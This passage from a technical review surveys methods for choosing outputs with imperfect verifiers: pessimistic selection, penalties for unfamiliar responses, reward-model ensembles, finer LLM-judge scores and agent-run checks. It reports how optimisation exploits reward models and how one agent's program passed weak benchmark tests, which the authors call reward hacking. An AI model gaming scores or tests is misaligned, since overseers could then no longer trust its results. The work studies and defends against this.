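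In Huang and colleagues' experiments with Phi-3-Mini as the generator, pessimistic selection showed its clearest gain with the weakest reward model, OASST. On GSM8K, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9%, which is not clearly different from zero. Pessimistic selection had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of reward model and benchmark, but most differences were within the uncertainty. With the 3-billion-parameter LLAMA-RM, it scored slightly lower on all three benchmarks. The comparison also favours pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β but fix best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. They suspect that the gains were small because these tasks mark answers only as right or wrong, where their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal.

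### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Pessimistic selection limits every high-scoring output in the same way. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative and instead lower the scores of individual responses that look unusual. They call the method caution, and it has four steps:

1. Have the generator answer ordinary prompts. The answers need no labels.
2. Train a small network, P, to predict the reward model's internal representation, T, of each response.
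3. During a search, measure how far P's prediction is from T for each candidate. The network has practised only on typical responses, so a large error suggests an unusual one.
4. Subtract λ times the squared error from the reward model's score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

Scoring a candidate takes two extra network passes, one through P and one through T, which can run in parallel with the reward model. The method assumes that the verifier's harmful mistakes occur mainly on unusual responses, so it offers little protection against errors that the generator makes routinely. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n when quality and scores are linear functions of a response's features, under further conditions they describe as "necessarily somewhat strong".

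They trained P only on GSM8K prompts, then tested it on GSM8K, on harder mathematics (MATH-500), and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidates and OASST as the reward model.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
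| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty more than reversed the decline, raising accuracy above the 79.3% peak reached with the reward model alone. But choosing the most familiar response, without using the reward model's score, did almost as well there and better on the other two benchmarks. Much of the gain therefore comes from favouring familiar responses rather than from correcting the score.

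Part of the penalty's effect may come from formatting. The wrong answer to the laundry problem, which the reward model ranked first of 1,000, dropped to 996th with the penalty. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because it lacked a final-answer line. Discarding responses without that line would be a much simpler way to fix that particular fault.

The detector's performance also depends on what P is trained to predict and on P's size. When P was trained to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. Larger versions of P predicted the representation more accurately but led to worse selections, because they also predicted the representations of unusual responses well.

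### Averages, minimums and ranks

An ensemble scores each candidate with several verifiers. The result depends on how the developer combines the scores, as in this invented example:

| Candidate | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 | Mean | Minimum | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 60 | 58 | 71 | 58 | 2.00 |
| Y | 72 | 70 | 68 | 70 | 68 | 1.67 |
| Z | 60 | 72 | 55 | 62 | 55 | 2.33 |

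The mean selects X because of one very high score, while the minimum and the average rank select Y. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that the mean is not conservative, since a single member that overrates an output can still raise its mean enough for it to be selected. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the output. However, a single verifier that underrates an excellent output can cause it to be rejected, and the scores must share a scale, or the verifier with the lowest numbers will always set the minimum. Another option in the same paper lowers the mean when the members disagree. Average rank does not need a shared scale, but it ignores the size of the score differences. It helped in translation and gave mixed results for images.

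All of these help only when the verifiers make different mistakes. If J verifiers have errors with the same variance, σ², and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has the variance

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)·ρ) / J

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the effective number of independent verifiers as J/(1 + (J − 1)·ρ), where J is the number of verifiers and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, five verifiers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and the effective number stays below two however many are added.

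In the Gaussian example where quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 with one verifier raises quality by 1.25. The mean of five verifiers with independent errors would raise it by 1.61, and a perfect verifier by 1.77. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five verifiers give 1.40 and an unlimited number only 1.44. Each verifier has to score every candidate, so under a fixed budget the ensemble's more accurate selection must also make up for having fewer candidates.

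In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested ensembles of reward models in both reranking and training. Ensembles did better than single models, and they did best when their members were pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, however, and some exploits still survived because every member had the same weakness.

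Later work supports this limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising against the average score of n ensemble members approaches the best possible result at a rate of 1/√n if the members share no bias. If they share a bias, it approaches the result of optimising for the biased score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models jointly supplied the reward for training a generator. Accuracy on GSM8K improved and then declined, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. One of the four was the generator itself, and training can exploit a score further than selection does, but adding the other three models did not prevent the decline.

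Afrin and Shihab also prove that the verifiers' scores alone can never reveal a shared error. Raising the assumed true quality of some outputs by h and lowering every verifier's error on those outputs by h leaves any set of scores unchanged, so the scores fit both accounts equally well.

Only an outside measure of quality can show whether verifiers share errors, but that measure is noisy too. If a developer subtracts one noisy human rating from every verifier's score, the rating's noise appears in all the differences and looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab instead use two ratings with independent errors. They calculate the verifiers' errors separately from each rating, then take the covariance between the two sets, which excludes the rating noise.

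### Finer and repeated scores

Improving the verifier can raise the quality of the selected output without weakening selection. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with the ties that whole-number scores produce. An LLM judge assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one. If it puts 60% on a score of 5 and 40% on 4 for one candidate, and 90% on 5 and 10% on 4 for another, it will usually report 5 for both. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 4.6 and 4.9, which separates the candidates without running the judge again. The developer needs access to these probabilities, or a two-stage workaround for models that don't provide them.

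In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 100 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect attempt to speed up a database query. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With averaged scores, it was right 69 times and wrong 31 times, and a 20-level scale raised the number of correct choices to 77. Breaking the original ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices, so the finer scores contained useful information. But they also turned some ties into wrong choices. In a large pool of candidates, ties limit how far selection can exploit a verifier, and finer scores remove that limit.

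Kwok and colleagues also tried scoring each attempt several times and splitting the question into three: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether its record is free of error messages. They measured how often the verifier preferred a successful attempt to a failed one on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands.

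| Change | Correct preferences before | Correct preferences after |
|---|---|---|
| Finest scale (20 levels) instead of the coarsest | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 evaluations instead of one | 74.7% | about 77.5% |
| Three criteria instead of any single one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Repeated scoring reduces only the random variation between evaluations. With K evaluations, the variance falls in proportion to 1/K, but a judge that overrates long answers will still overrate them every time. Separate criteria help when a broad question leads the judge to focus on one aspect and neglect the others, but they can't reveal a fault that none of them covers.

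To choose among N candidates, Kwok and colleagues run a tournament. They arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours, so that every candidate appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels any preference the judge has for a position. The k candidates with the best results become pivots. Every other candidate then meets each pivot, and the pivots meet one another. This takes

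N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons. For 20 candidates and three pivots, that is 74, compared with 190 for every possible pair. Their standard setting scores each comparison eight times on each of three criteria, which brings the total to 1,776 judge calls.

With five attempts per task from GPT-5.5, the method raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5%. A perfect choice among the same attempts would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt from each of three models, it raised the rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, a quarter of the possible gain. The verifier is useful in these searches over three to five candidates, but they are too small to test whether it resists over-optimisation.

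### Gathering evidence

A judge that only reads an agent's record can miss a fault that the record doesn't show, no matter how often it reads it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, let the verifier run its own checks on the finished work:

1. One language model breaks the agent's record and final answer into separate claims.
2. Another lists what the task requires. It does not receive the agent's account, so the agent's own description of success can't narrow the requirements. A third model looks for missing or excessive requirements.
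3. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another carries it out in a copy of the agent's working environment, and a third reviews the evidence.
4. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict, from "verified" down to "refuted". A check that fails to run never counts as a pass.

The search returns the candidate with the best verdict. Sun and colleagues compared this new method with the older LLM-as-a-Verifier on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, with five attempts per task and the same language model for both methods. The new method solved 80 tasks and LLM-as-a-Verifier solved 74. Choosing the best attempt every time would have solved 86. LLM-as-a-Verifier had previously solved about 78 using a different model and access to its score probabilities.

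The comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the top-ranked attempts passed, and scoring with only a few possible verdicts produces more ties than a continuous score does. A user who had to choose one of the tied attempts would sometimes pick one that fails.

Evidence can also mislead a verifier. Among the 36 tasks with both passing and failing attempts, the verifier got six wrong. In two, it checked a failed attempt against files that the agent had changed. In another two, it applied a requirement too literally and rejected the only attempt that passed. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks.

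In one case, the verifier found an error that the benchmark had missed. The task asked for a fast program to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a two-by-two matrix for which the program's answer did not satisfy the equation in the task. The benchmark's correctness tests covered only one matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues describe the program as reward hacking, but the failure looks more like a rounding error, since the matrix had entries of around 5 × 10²³. Either way, the benchmark's pass was a false positive that a judge reading the record would have had little chance of catching.

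The same checks can guide an agent while it works. When told which checks had failed, the agent solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 computer-security tasks instead of 37. These gains come from revising the work rather than from selecting among finished attempts. The runs with feedback took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not give the unassisted agent equal computation for further attempts.
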